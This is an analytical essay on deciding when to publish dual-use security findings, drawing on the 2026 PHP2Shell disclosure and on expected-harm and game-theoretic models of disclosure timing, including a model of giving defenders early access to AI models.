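# Deciding whether to publish dual-use findings when attackers, defenders and the pace of their race are uncertain

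## The decision and the three assumptions behind it

A dual-use finding is knowledge that people can use both to cause harm and to prevent it. A description of a software flaw is a common example, since a programmer needs much the same information to fix the flaw as a criminal needs to break in through it. Biology, cryptography and AI research also produce dual-use findings. Whoever makes such a finding has to decide whom to tell, what to tell them and when. The decision is hard because a public warning reaches potential attackers as well as the people at risk.

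On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif faced this decision, having found a flaw that let a stranger take over web servers running the programming language PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that PHP runs about 70% of all websites. PHP2Shell is the nickname for this flaw and a closely related one. Publishing immediately would have warned site owners before they had a fix to install, but staying silent would have left their sites open to the next person who found the flaw. Calif told PHP's maintainers, the small group of developers who look after the language, and the public learned of the flaw ten weeks later.

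### The range of options

| Option | Who learns of the finding | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody but the finder | Nothing | Never, unless it leaks |
| Private notice | Those who can fix it | Everything | At once; the public may never hear |
| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | Those who can fix it, then everybody | Full details for the fixers, some or all of them for the public | The public hears after a fix or when the deadline passes |
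| Publication without the working method | Everybody | That the weakness exists and how to reduce the danger | Before or after a fix |
| Full publication | Everybody | Everything, often with a working attack | At once, sometimes with no warning to the maker |

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, a guide from a centre that coordinates between software makers and the people who find flaws in their products, describes the usual motives for publishing or withholding a finding. People keep quiet in the hope that no attacker will find the same flaw, and makers sometimes also want to avoid bad press. Those who hold back only the method want to slow attackers down while users protect themselves. Those who publish everything want to let users press the maker for a fix and other researchers check the result.

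The names vary by author. CERT/CC uses "private disclosure" for a maker that warns only its own customers, which rarely works for software that anyone can download. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) calls private talks between finder and maker "direct disclosure" and uses "coordinated disclosure" when an intermediary is involved. It says coordinated disclosure is now the standard practice, nearly always with a fixed period for the maker to produce a fix.

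Some finders cannot choose freely from the table. Coordinated disclosure is impossible when there is no one to coordinate with. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) discusses an imagined medical device, implanted in many patients, whose manufacturer has gone out of business. A finder can then tell the public, a trusted group such as an emergency response team, or nobody. The law also narrows the choice. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 forbid researchers to publish details before a fix exists, and forbid anyone to share them with a foreign organisation other than the maker. They also require makers to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days (*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, 2026), so a private notice to a Chinese company also reaches the government.

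### From discovery to installed fix

The PHP case went through every stage a software flaw can go through. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives most of the dates. In 2024, while fixing something else, a developer noticed that PHP could corrupt its own data if it ran out of memory at the wrong moment. Someone suggested that an attacker might be able to use this, but nobody could find a way, so there was no exploit, meaning a working method of using a flaw to cause harm.

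The security team drafted several patches to fix the flaw, but each had a drawback. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one broke compatibility with older code, another gave attackers a new way to knock servers offline, and a third forced changes on thousands of extensions that other people had written. The team decided by consensus, could not agree, and let the work stall for months. All this time the flaw was a zero-day, meaning that the maker had no fix for it. The maker had known of the underlying problem for about two years, although people often take "zero-day" to mean that the maker is unaware of the flaw.

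Calif's report of 11 August 2026 included a real attack, and the fix became urgent. An embargo began, during which selected parties knew of the finding but the public did not. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, named after the company's programme for securing open-source software, describes two months in which firms such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, prepared protections before the announcement. Each firm that joins an embargo can help but might also leak the finding. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reported that OpenAI has since used the case to develop a five-stage plan, under which the maintainers decide who learns of a finding first.

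The embargo held until 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the catalogue numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score, but no technical details. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread before the firm could delete it. The PHP team had already issued a public notice that two critical flaws existed, without saying what they were. *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026) quotes this notice, in which the team reserved the right to release early if details got out or attacks began. The team brought the release forward by only one day, to 21 October, because the distributors who deliver PHP to most users were still packaging the fix.

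The release made the flaw an N-day, meaning that it is public and has a fix but is still open wherever nobody has installed that fix. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. This period is dangerous because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for PHP 8.1 and older, so servers running those versions stay exposed until their owners move to a newer version or find some other protection.

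Attackers were trying to exploit PHP2Shell before the patch gap opened. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dated the earliest attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix and three days before the catalogue numbers leaked. This suggests either independent discovery or an earlier leak that went unnoticed. Attempts don't always succeed, and two days after the fix was released, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) still reported no confirmed compromise. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK) later reported confirmation, but not the mass attacks that many had feared.

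### Attackers, defenders and pace

Whether ten weeks of secrecy was right depends on three quantities that would go into any calculation of expected harm. Calif and the maintainers could only guess at them in August.

**Attacker capability** is who can use the finding, how soon, and with how much money and effort. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Less skilled people cannot use what they read, and more skilled people may already have the knowledge. The zone's boundaries depend on what the finder releases. Ready-made attack code can be used by people with hardly any skill, while a scientific insight alone mostly helps strong groups that lacked only that idea.

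The zone also moves with the tools available. Tzadik and colleagues, who work for the security company Wiz and found the PHP flaws independently, wrote that the attack needed a chain of steps close to the limit of what human researchers can manage. With current AI models, they built working versions for several web applications in hours. They are specialists, so their result is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same models. But it explains how a flaw that looked unusable in 2024 became critical in 2026, although the underlying weakness was already there.

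**Defender responsiveness** covers whether a fix exists, how fast somebody makes it and how fast users install it. The defender response time is the time to make the fix plus the time to install it. In the PHP case, making the fix took 71 days from Calif's report, or about two years from the first signs of trouble. Lent and colleagues point out that defenders spend their days sorting alerts and handling incidents, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one promising flaw. Maintainers also have to read far more reports now. Between July and October 2026, the PHP team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

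**Pace** has two parts. One is how soon others would find the same thing anyway, which the rediscovery rate expresses as a yearly chance. OpenAI reported the cause of the PHP flaw on the same day as Calif, and Wiz reported further routes of attack on 24 August. Three reports in two weeks would suggest a very high rate if the finders had worked independently, but Calif was working within OpenAI's programme and with an OpenAI model, so two of the three were searching the same code at the same time with related tools. Wiz's report is better evidence that outsiders could find the same thing.

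Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a finding adds less harm if attackers would have discovered it themselves. But they think a researcher should not publish on the grounds that another researcher soon will, because everyone in the field could offer the same excuse. They suggest asking instead which decision one would want the whole field to adopt.

The other part of pace is how long a defence lasts before attackers adapt. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, warn that publishing a defence may prompt attackers to find ways around it. A fix can also prove incomplete even if attackers don't adapt. On the day of the PHP release, Tzadik and colleagues wrote that the patch removed every variant of the problem. Two days later a related flaw became public, and it was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November, as Arghire (2026)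 reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. (RCE, or remote code execution, lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine.) PHP released seven more critical fixes that same day, including one for an incomplete PHP2Shell repair, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

The three quantities are linked. A better AI model makes attackers more capable and rediscovery more likely, and it also helps maintainers check reports. Estimates made by changing one quantity and holding the others fixed will often be wrong.

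### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

Publication is easiest to justify for software, because a patch often removes the flaw completely and an automatic update can deliver it to millions of machines. Patching can take only days in an emergency, but it ordinarily takes longer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, gives a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026 for fixing flaws that outsiders reported in Google's Chrome browser, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. For makers who receive reports through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on flaws from independent finders, the latest median was 148 days, though from only 28 cases.

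A weakness in a cipher's mathematics takes an order of magnitude longer to fix, and it affects everyone who relies on the cipher. A mistake in one program's use of a cipher is an ordinary software flaw. Sender and receiver have to use the same cipher, so nobody can switch alone. It takes years for experts to agree on a successor and test it, and for it to reach bank cards, industrial equipment and other hardware that may have no way to update. The replacement also can't protect messages that somebody copied earlier and can now read. So there is a case for announcing early that a cipher is weak while withholding the method, although other mathematicians would then know where to look.

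A pathogen has no maker who could release a fix. Defence means a vaccine, a drug or a change in how people live, and each has to reach people one by one. Shevlane and Dafoe cite HIV as a virus for which nobody had produced a vaccine. A paper on how to make such a virus loses most of its defensive value if no vaccine is in prospect, though the case for publishing gets stronger if a treatment could follow reasonably soon. They find the same difficulty outside biology. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anybody build a better shelter.

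Applying one field's customs to another therefore brings in unstated assumptions. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model for several months in 2019, Aaron Gokaslan, a student who had helped to replicate it, objected that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month. A month makes sense if a patch can be ready by then, but there was no patch for convincing machine-written text. Nor is there one for a cloned voice on the telephone, because the criminal exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

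Most of these estimates will be poor, so researchers should write down their assumptions where others can dispute them. USENIX Security, a leading research conference, has moved a little in this direction. Davis and colleagues report that submissions for 2026 must analyse whom the work and its publication might affect, or justify another approach. But a list of affected people doesn't include an estimate of what attackers can do. That estimate should be a range as wide as the evidence requires, which is often very wide. In 2024 the PHP team knew that nobody had found a way to use the flaw, but this was weak evidence about what somebody might find later. Data on undisclosed flaws are even scarcer because, as CERT/CC observes, those flaws are hidden by definition. The range also must not depend on the decision its author already prefers. A researcher who wants to publish can say that attackers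 surely know already, and a company that wants silence can say that they would never find out. One check is to assume the same attackers on both sides of the comparison. If they are too unskilled to benefit from publication, they are probably also too unskilled to find the flaw during an embargo.

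## How expected harm changes with each assumption

Judging whether publishing a finding would reduce harm requires comparing a future in which the finder publishes with one in which the finder keeps quiet. Attackers and defenders keep learning in both. Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework on this comparison.

### What publication adds for each side

The same two questions apply to attackers and defenders. Would the group get the knowledge anyway, through its own research or from somebody else? If its members read the publication, could they understand and use it? For defenders, understanding an attack is not enough to stop it. Somebody also has to look for a defence, an adequate one has to exist, and the people at risk have to be able to get it and afford it.

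*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a formula for how much publishing helps a group that might obtain the knowledge anyway. The paper is about releasing AI models, but the formula also works for other knowledge. Suppose a group would obtain the knowledge by itself at a constant rate λ per year. Without publication, the chance that the group still lacks the knowledge after t years is e^(−λt). If the knowledge is worth q to the group, publishing today raises the expected value of what the group has at that date by q·e^(−λt).

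In one of Commey's examples, attackers acquire the knowledge at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and it is equally useful to both. After a year, publication adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders, most of whom would have had the knowledge anyway. A difference in usefulness can outweigh a difference in speed. In another example, attackers acquire the knowledge four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of it, and publication still adds slightly more for attackers (0.68 against 0.61).

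These figures measure capability. Estimating harm also requires knowing how much damage attackers do with each unit of capability and how much defenders prevent. Shevlane and Dafoe count only effects on security, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

### Norms borrowed from software security

Shevlane and Dafoe complain that AI researchers adopted both the vocabulary and the conclusions of an older debate about software flaws, where the availability of patches often made disclosure the better choice. They argue that nobody can assume the same conclusions hold for AI, and that AI researchers should learn from a wider set of fields. They do not claim that AI research favours attackers overall.

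*FLARE-AI* (2026) presents a reporting system for flaws in AI models that borrows from three decades of coordinated disclosure. It acknowledges that coordinated disclosure offers no precedent for many machine-learning cases, such as a single flaw that can affect AI systems from several developers at once. Publishing habits also still differ between security and AI venues. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers on AI security at security venues, compared with 332 attack papers and 297 defence papers at AI venues. These counts are weak evidence of who benefits, since defenders read attack papers as well.

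If the argument is right, publication should look worse in fields where fixes are slow. American freight trains are a good test. A device on the last wagon exchanges radio messages with the locomotive and can apply the brakes, but the protocol has no authentication, so anyone with the right radio equipment can forge a command. According to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*, somebody reported the flaw to the Association of American Railroads in 2005. Neil Smith found it again in 2012 and spent years trying to get it fixed. A magazine article in 2016 and a conference talk by Eric Reuter in 2018 made the flaw public, but the industry still did nothing. It has since announced that it will upgrade about 70,000 devices, beginning in 2026. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, said no software fix was planned.

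So publicity did little to help defenders for years, as the argument implies. But it doesn't seem to have helped attackers either. *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists no known public exploitation. The reason is unclear. CISA told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need access to the tracks, deep knowledge of the protocol and specialised equipment, while Smith said that hardware costing under $500 would work from a very long distance. Some people are willing to stop trains. In 2023, somebody disrupted 20 of them in Poland by broadcasting a stop command over a different unencrypted system.

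With master-keyed locks, by contrast, publication helped attackers little and helped anyone about to buy locks a good deal. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes how the trade reacted when Blaze published the master-key method mentioned earlier. Angry locksmiths wrote to say both that everyone in the trade already knew the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. Blaze had heard that the industry had known for over half a century without warning customers, while students and burglars rediscovered the method and passed it on. Replacing the locks was slow, but designs that resisted the attack had already been on sale and had sold poorly because buyers did not know they needed them.

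A slow fix therefore does not by itself determine whether to publish. In the lock case, the answer depended on Shevlane and Dafoe's other question, whether attackers had the knowledge anyway. That question is easy to overlook. In 2013 an English court barred researchers from publishing key sections of a paper on the immobilisers that stop thieves from starting cars. Communications of the ACM quotes the judge as weighing academic free speech against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". Both matter, but how much the ban protected those cars depended on what car thieves already knew and on whether anyone would replace the immobilisers in the meantime. USENIX, the association that had accepted the paper, published it in 2015.

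Conclusions drawn from software may be most misleading in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, but treats the overall balance as an open question.

### A small model of expected harm

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, made an early attempt to put numbers on the choice. Call the harm after everyone learns of a flaw C_pub, and the extra harm while only a few attackers know of it C_priv. Disclosure costs C_pub for certain. Silence costs nothing unless attackers rediscover the flaw, which happens with probability p, and then it costs C_priv + C_pub. Disclosure is therefore better only if

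p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the private phase does a tenth as much harm as the public phase, p, the chance that someone else would find the flaw, has to exceed 91% for disclosure to reduce expected harm. Rescorla thought p was usually far lower, because software seemed to contain so many flaws that two people would seldom find the same one. He concluded that the data did not show a benefit from finding and disclosing flaws. Thor Lancelot Simon replied on a mailing list that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. In June 2004, Rescorla conceded that how often people independently rediscover flaws was an open question.

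That calculation leaves out time, so it can't show what happens when attackers or defenders get faster. The following model includes time. Its inputs are invented for illustration, and harm is in arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Harm per year while all systems are exposed and attackers are active | 100 |
| r | Rediscovery rate | 1% to 20% a year |
| w | Attackers' delay after publication | 0.1 years (about five weeks) |
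| F | Time until a fix is ready | 0.25 years |
| 1/m | Mean time until users install the fix | 0.5 years |
| H | Horizon, the period over which harm counts | 5 years |

**Secrecy without a fix.** The chance that attackers have found the flaw by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding this up over the whole horizon gives the expected number of years in which they can use it, and multiplying by L gives the cost:

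L × [H − (1 − e^(−rH))/r]

With r at 1% the cost is 12. It is 65 at 5.7% and 184 at 20%. (The formula treats r as a continuous rate, which differs slightly from a yearly chance.)

**Publishing at once.** Attacks begin after w, and until F nobody has a fix. From then on the exposed share of systems shrinks steadily, which adds the equivalent of 1/m years of full exposure. As long as w is shorter than F, the cost is

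L × [(F − w) + 1/m] = 100 × (0.15 + 0.5) = 65.

**Coordinated disclosure when the fix is ready.** Users start installing at F and attacks start at F + w. By then a share e^(−mw) of the systems, or 82%, is still exposed. The cost is about

L × e^(−mw)/m = 100 × 0.82 × 0.5 = 41,

plus a small term for the chance that attackers discover the flaw before the fix. That term is about 0.3 when r is 5.7% and about 1 when r is 20%.

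Coordinated disclosure beats immediate publication here however high r is, because we assume that publishing does not speed up the fix. This comparison slightly understates the benefits of immediate publication, since a maker may hurry once customers ask questions, and users can sometimes switch off the vulnerable feature while they wait. Immediate publication also becomes a serious option when there is nobody to coordinate with or when an embargo would leak.

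### Break-even values and best guesses

The break-even value of r, at which two options have the same expected harm, is 5.7% between secrecy and immediate publication and about 3.5% between secrecy and coordinated disclosure. To choose between two options, the finder only has to judge whether r is above or below their break-even value, rather than estimate r precisely.

Even a respectable estimate can be too close to the break-even value to settle the decision. *SoK* cites an estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which is exactly the break-even value with immediate publication. The match is a coincidence, since it depends on the invented inputs. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a reason to expect higher rates in future, because AI agents let many separate actors find the same flaw with little effort, which shortens the head start that coordinated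 disclosure relies on.

A finder who reduces an uncertain r to a single best guess can reach the opposite decision from one who has the same beliefs but averages the harm over the possible values. Suppose a finder thinks r is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. The expected harm from secrecy is 12 in the first case and 184 in the second, which averages to 98, so immediate publication is clearly better at 65. Now suppose the finder starts from a best guess instead. For a quantity this uncertain, a natural choice is the geometric mean, 4.5%, which is as many times larger than 1% as it is smaller than 20%. At 4.5%, the expected harm from secrecy is 52, so secrecy is better.

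Using the best guess for r underestimates expected harm because the bad case adds far more harm than the good case avoids. Using the average of the two rates, 10.5%, comes closer but overestimates it, giving 111 instead of 98, because each further increase in r adds less harm than the last. The safe method is to calculate the harm at each plausible value of r and then average the results.

Break-even analysis also works for probabilities. If r is either 1% or 20%, secrecy has higher expected harm than immediate publication when the finder thinks the higher rate has more than about a 31% chance of being right. For secrecy to have higher expected harm than coordinated disclosure, that chance only has to exceed 17%. People who disagree about whether the chance is 40% or 80% can still agree to reject secrecy, because both figures are above these thresholds.

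Commey proved that a simple version of his model has at most one break-even rate of substitution by attackers, above which broad release is better than controlled access, where the developer hosts the model and can cut users off. There may be none, if misuse by casual attackers or irreversible losses are severe enough to rule out release at any rate. He then ran a fuller version with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow input ranges, 18.3% with medium ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. These shares are not probabilities, as he points out, but they differ enough that an analyst needs to choose the ends of each range as carefully as the middle.

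### Faster attacks and faster installation

Five weeks is a generous guess for w. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argued that AI would dramatically shorten the time between a disclosure and attacks on unpatched systems. *SoK* found no such shortening up to 2026, but the delay was already short. Among flaws known to have been attacked within 90 days of their public record, the median was two to five days. That figure excludes flaws that nobody attacked, so it understates the typical delay, but we should still check what happens when w is zero.

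| Attackers' delay w (years) | Mean installation time 1/m (years) | Cost of publishing at once | Cost of coordinated disclosure | Break-even r, secrecy against coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 65 | 41 | 3.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 75 | 50 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 35 | 10 | 0.8% |

Losing the five weeks adds between about 6 and 10 units of expected harm. Cutting the mean installation time from six months to about five weeks removes around 40, whether or not attackers act instantly. With both changes, expected harm under coordinated disclosure is 10 units, a quarter of what it was at the start. So in this example, defenders who can speed up installation have little to fear from faster exploitation.

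Fast installation is realistic for some software. *SoK* cites a measurement in which silent updates reached half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines in 27 days, which corresponds to a mean installation time of about 0.11 years on the model's curve. Installation is slower on company machines, and the same survey cites a case where a patch could take more than six months to reach 90% of them. The last column supports Rescorla's expectation that automatic patching would make disclosure more attractive. With quick installation, coordinated disclosure is the better choice even for flaws that only one outsider in a few hundred would find in a year.

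Slow installation reverses this, at least at first sight. If users take five years on average to install a fix, as they might with locks or railway equipment, coordinated disclosure has an expected harm of 297 over a five-year horizon, and secrecy does less harm unless r is above about 44%. The train-brake flaw suggests a much lower r. It was rediscovered twice in the 13 years after the first report, or about 15% a year, and even this may be too high, because Reuter could have known of the 2016 article. On these numbers, Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about fields without quick fixes looks right.

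But the result depends heavily on the horizon. Over 20 years, with r at 5.7%, expected harm is 807 under secrecy and about 480 under disclosure, and the break-even rate drops from 44% to about 3%. This is because manufacturers keep building a secret flaw into new equipment, whereas disclosure at least starts the replacement. Blaze made the same complaint about the lock industry. Two people can therefore agree on every estimate and still disagree about publishing if one cares about the next few years and the other about the life of the equipment.

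### What the model omits

The model leaves out the benefits of research. Other scientists learn from a published flaw and may find a way to prevent all flaws of that kind. These benefits can be large enough to determine whether publishing is the better choice. When Commey raised the benefits of release from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest, the share of cases in which controlled access won fell from 31.5% to 6.5%. When he increased the speed at which attackers find substitutes, across the full range he considered, that share fell only from 25.3% to 12.9%.

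The model also has every attacker doing harm at the full rate from the first day, but a spy agency may save an exploit for a few targets so that nobody notices it. If attackers working in secret did harm at a fifth of that rate, the expected harm from secrecy would be 37 with r at 20%, less than from coordinated disclosure. These attackers might also pick the most valuable targets, which would raise the figure again.

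Detection matters even more. In the model, a rediscovered flaw stays open until the end of the horizon, as if no victim ever noticed. If somebody instead notices the attacks after a month, a fix takes the usual three months, and users install it at the usual pace, the expected harm from secrecy falls from 65 to 19 with r at 5.7%, and from 184 to 49 with r at 20%. Secrecy then does less harm than immediate publication in both cases, although coordinated disclosure remains better at the higher rate. Rescorla cited a claim that attackers' discoveries became public after about a month. *SoK* cites a study in which zero-day attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure, and with that delay the expected harm from secrecy is 34 at the lower rate. A finder considering secrecy should therefore ask how quickly anyone would notice an attack. For a flaw that lets a thief copy data without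 leaving a trace, the original figures may be closer to the truth.

Finally, the inputs change together. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a company whose repair team has limited capacity. Finding more flaws improves security up to a point, after which the queue grows, the team gets worse at sorting urgent reports from trivial ones, and the backlog leaves the company exposed. In the terms used here, the AI tools that raise r can also raise F and 1/m. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) likewise finds that security depends on the relative speeds of attack, discovery and patching. In its numerical example, AI speeds up all three, but discovery by defenders cannot keep up with the growth in attackers, so the expected number of exploits goes from finite to unbounded despite faster patching. Near the boundary between finite and unbounded, small changes in the rates had large effects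 on expected exploitation, so separate best guesses for each rate would be least reliable there.

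## What economic and game models say about timing

The analysis so far has treated the time until a fix is ready as given. But the software maker chooses how hard to work on a fix, users choose whether to install it, and attackers decide whether flaws are worth looking for. Economists study such situations as games, in which each player chooses the best response to what the others do.

### How a deadline moves the maker

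*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a game between a planner and a software maker. The planner, who acts in the public interest as CERT/CC does, moves first and announces a protected period, the time the maker has before the planner publishes the flaw. The maker then chooses when to release a patch. Patching quickly costs more because programmers have to drop other work, but a delay leaves customers exposed for longer, and attacks become more frequent once the flaw is public.

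The maker bears only part of its customers' losses, for example through lost sales, so it releases the patch later than is best for society. A shorter protected period makes delay more expensive for the maker, so it releases the patch sooner.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how far this works. Suppose a patch released on day τ costs 3,600/τ to produce, so halving the time doubles the cost. Attacks do 1 unit of harm a day before publication and 10 units a day from publication until the patch. The maker bears a quarter of that harm. If the protected period is T days and the maker patches after it ends, the maker's cost is

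3,600/τ + ¼ × [T + 10 × (τ − T)].

If the maker patches in time, the bracket is simply τ. The cost to society is the same sum without the quarter.

| Protected period | Day on which the maker patches | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| None (immediate publication) | 38 | 474 |
| 20 days | 38 | 294 |
| 60 days | 60 | 120 |
| 90 days | 90 | 130 |
| Unlimited | 120 | 150 |

Without a deadline, the maker takes 120 days to release a patch, although 60 would be best for society. With any deadline between 38 and 120 days, the maker releases the patch on the day the deadline expires, so the planner chooses 60. A 20-day deadline is worse than none, because the maker still takes 38 days and attackers know about the flaw for the last 18.

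The result depends on the share of the harm that the maker bears. A maker that bore all of it would patch on day 60 without a deadline. A maker that bore only 2% would miss a 60-day deadline and patch on day 134. The total cost to society would then be 828, nearly twice the 433 with no deadline. With that maker, the best protected period is 134 days. A planner who knows everything about the attackers but misjudges the maker's share of the harm can therefore choose a harmful deadline.

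*Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2007) extended this kind of model to a flaw that affects several makers. It found that the planner's best deadline may not lead every maker to release a patch. When every maker does release one, the deadline lies between those the planner would have set for each maker separately, so the slowest maker gets less time than it would have had alone.

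### Users and attackers also choose

In *Network Security*, Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010) modelled the patch gap with a software maker that chooses how much to invest in security and whether to disclose flaws. They reasoned that installing an update is about equally inconvenient for most users, because it mainly means stopping work and restarting the machine, but the damage from an attack varies widely. Users with little to lose therefore skip the update. Disclosure helps the users who install it but can leave the others worse off than if the maker had not disclosed the flaw.

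Canann (2019), in *Essays in Applied and Computational Game Theory*, added a profit-seeking attacker who can pay to search for a zero-day, exploit a flaw that the maker has just patched, or give up. Exploiting a patched flaw is free in the model but works only against users who have not installed the patch, whereas a zero-day works against everyone.

Canann's worked example has three users, with importance ¼, ½ and ¾. An unharmed user gains twice their importance from the software. A user the attacker hits gains nothing and loses an amount equal to their importance. Installing an update takes 1 off a user's payoff, which stands for an hour of lost work. The attacker's search succeeds half the time, or a third of the time after the maker has patched a flaw. Canann deducts 0.125 from the attacker's payoff for searching. The table extends the example to larger deductions for searching and to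 updates that take half an hour, and gives the users' combined payoff once the maker has found a flaw.

| Attacker's cost of searching | Silence | Disclosure, updates cost 1 | Disclosure, updates cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.125) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Medium (0.6) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| High (0.8) | 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

When searching is expensive, an attacker who hears nothing gives up, and all three users keep the full benefit. A patch would bring the attacker back, so silence is always best in this case, as Canann proved. When searching has a medium cost, the attacker searches if the maker stays silent, but prefers to attack users who have not installed the patch if the maker releases one. Disclosure is then better if those users' losses plus the others' installation costs are smaller than the expected losses from a search. In the example, this is true only when updates are quick.

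When searching is cheap, the attacker does some of both. In Canann's original example, the attacker exploits the patched flaw two-thirds of the time and searches for a zero-day otherwise. The least important user never installs the update, and the middle one does so three-quarters of the time. Silence gives the users a higher payoff here too. (The formal condition that Canann states for cheap searches points to disclosure in this example, but it does not follow from the payoffs, which favour silence even by the dissertation's own welfare formulas.)

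Two of the assumptions favour keeping a flaw secret. The model has only one attacker, so a high search cost removes the threat completely. In reality, a spy agency may still search when the cost deters a criminal. The game is also played only once, which leaves out the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw in later years.

Canann also argued that policy should shift towards nondisclosure because zero-days seemed to be getting more expensive. According to a Symantec report that Canann quotes, only 27% of 140 groups that carried out targeted attacks had ever used one. AI is now lowering the cost of searching, which weakens that argument. But the lowest search costs do not necessarily favour disclosure, as the first row shows. Faster installation matters more there than the cost of searching.

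### Whether repairs use up the flaws

The case for finding and fixing flaws usually rests on the idea that each repair leaves fewer for attackers to discover. If so, people should find fewer flaws in a given program as it ages. Rescorla looked for this decline and found no clear evidence of it. His data were compatible with a constant rate of discovery over long periods, which would mean that years of repairs had not measurably reduced the number of flaws left to find.

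This does not prove that repairs are useless, because a slow decline is hard to distinguish from no decline in noisy records, and a program that keeps changing acquires new flaws while people remove old ones. But if the supply of flaws is practically endless, disclosure cannot be justified on the grounds that it depletes the supply. The benefit of publishing a flaw has to come from protecting people against that flaw, so it depends on whether an attacker would have found it.

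Rescorla thought this unlikely because programs contain so many bugs. In *Re: Paper announcement*, a reply on a security mailing list, Cramer (2004) cited estimates of one bug for every 10 to 100 lines of code, which would give a million-line program at least 10,000. He objected that Rescorla's reasoning ignored how people discover vulnerabilities. Their methods greatly affect the chance that a particular flaw is found. If researchers found 100 of 10,000 flaws a year at random, each flaw would have a 1% chance of discovery. If half of those finds came from the 200 flaws that common tools detect most easily, each of the 200 would have a 25% chance. A finder who used the same tools as everyone else has probably found one of the 200.

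### Giving defenders the new model first

AI shortens the head start that coordinated disclosure gives defenders, and attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours. *The Oracle's Gambit* therefore proposes delaying attackers' access to the AI model instead.

Their game has three players: an AI lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and chooses how many weeks the pre-release window lasts. The defender gets the new model at once, while the attacker has to use the previous generation until the window closes. With a window of zero, everyone gets the model at once. The lab can also withhold it from both sides for all 48 weeks of the game. The defender and the attacker then race, and each can attempt one step on one flaw per week.

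The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also find the flaw by working backwards from the patch. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Each week after that, another 11% of all systems install the patch, so all of them have it after about nine weeks. One week of attacks does 1 unit of damage if no system has the patch, and proportionally less as more systems install it.

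A step's chance of succeeding in a given week depends on the AI model used. Landolt and colleagues used a language model to simulate a panel of experts, which estimated the success rates for five models released between 2024 and 2026. The average wait for a step, in weeks, is 1 divided by its success rate. The last two columns below add up these waits for each generation, plus a week for the defender to ship the patch.

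| AI model | Find a flaw | Build an exploit | Write a patch | Test a patch | Weeks to an exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 39 | 35 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 7 | 10 |

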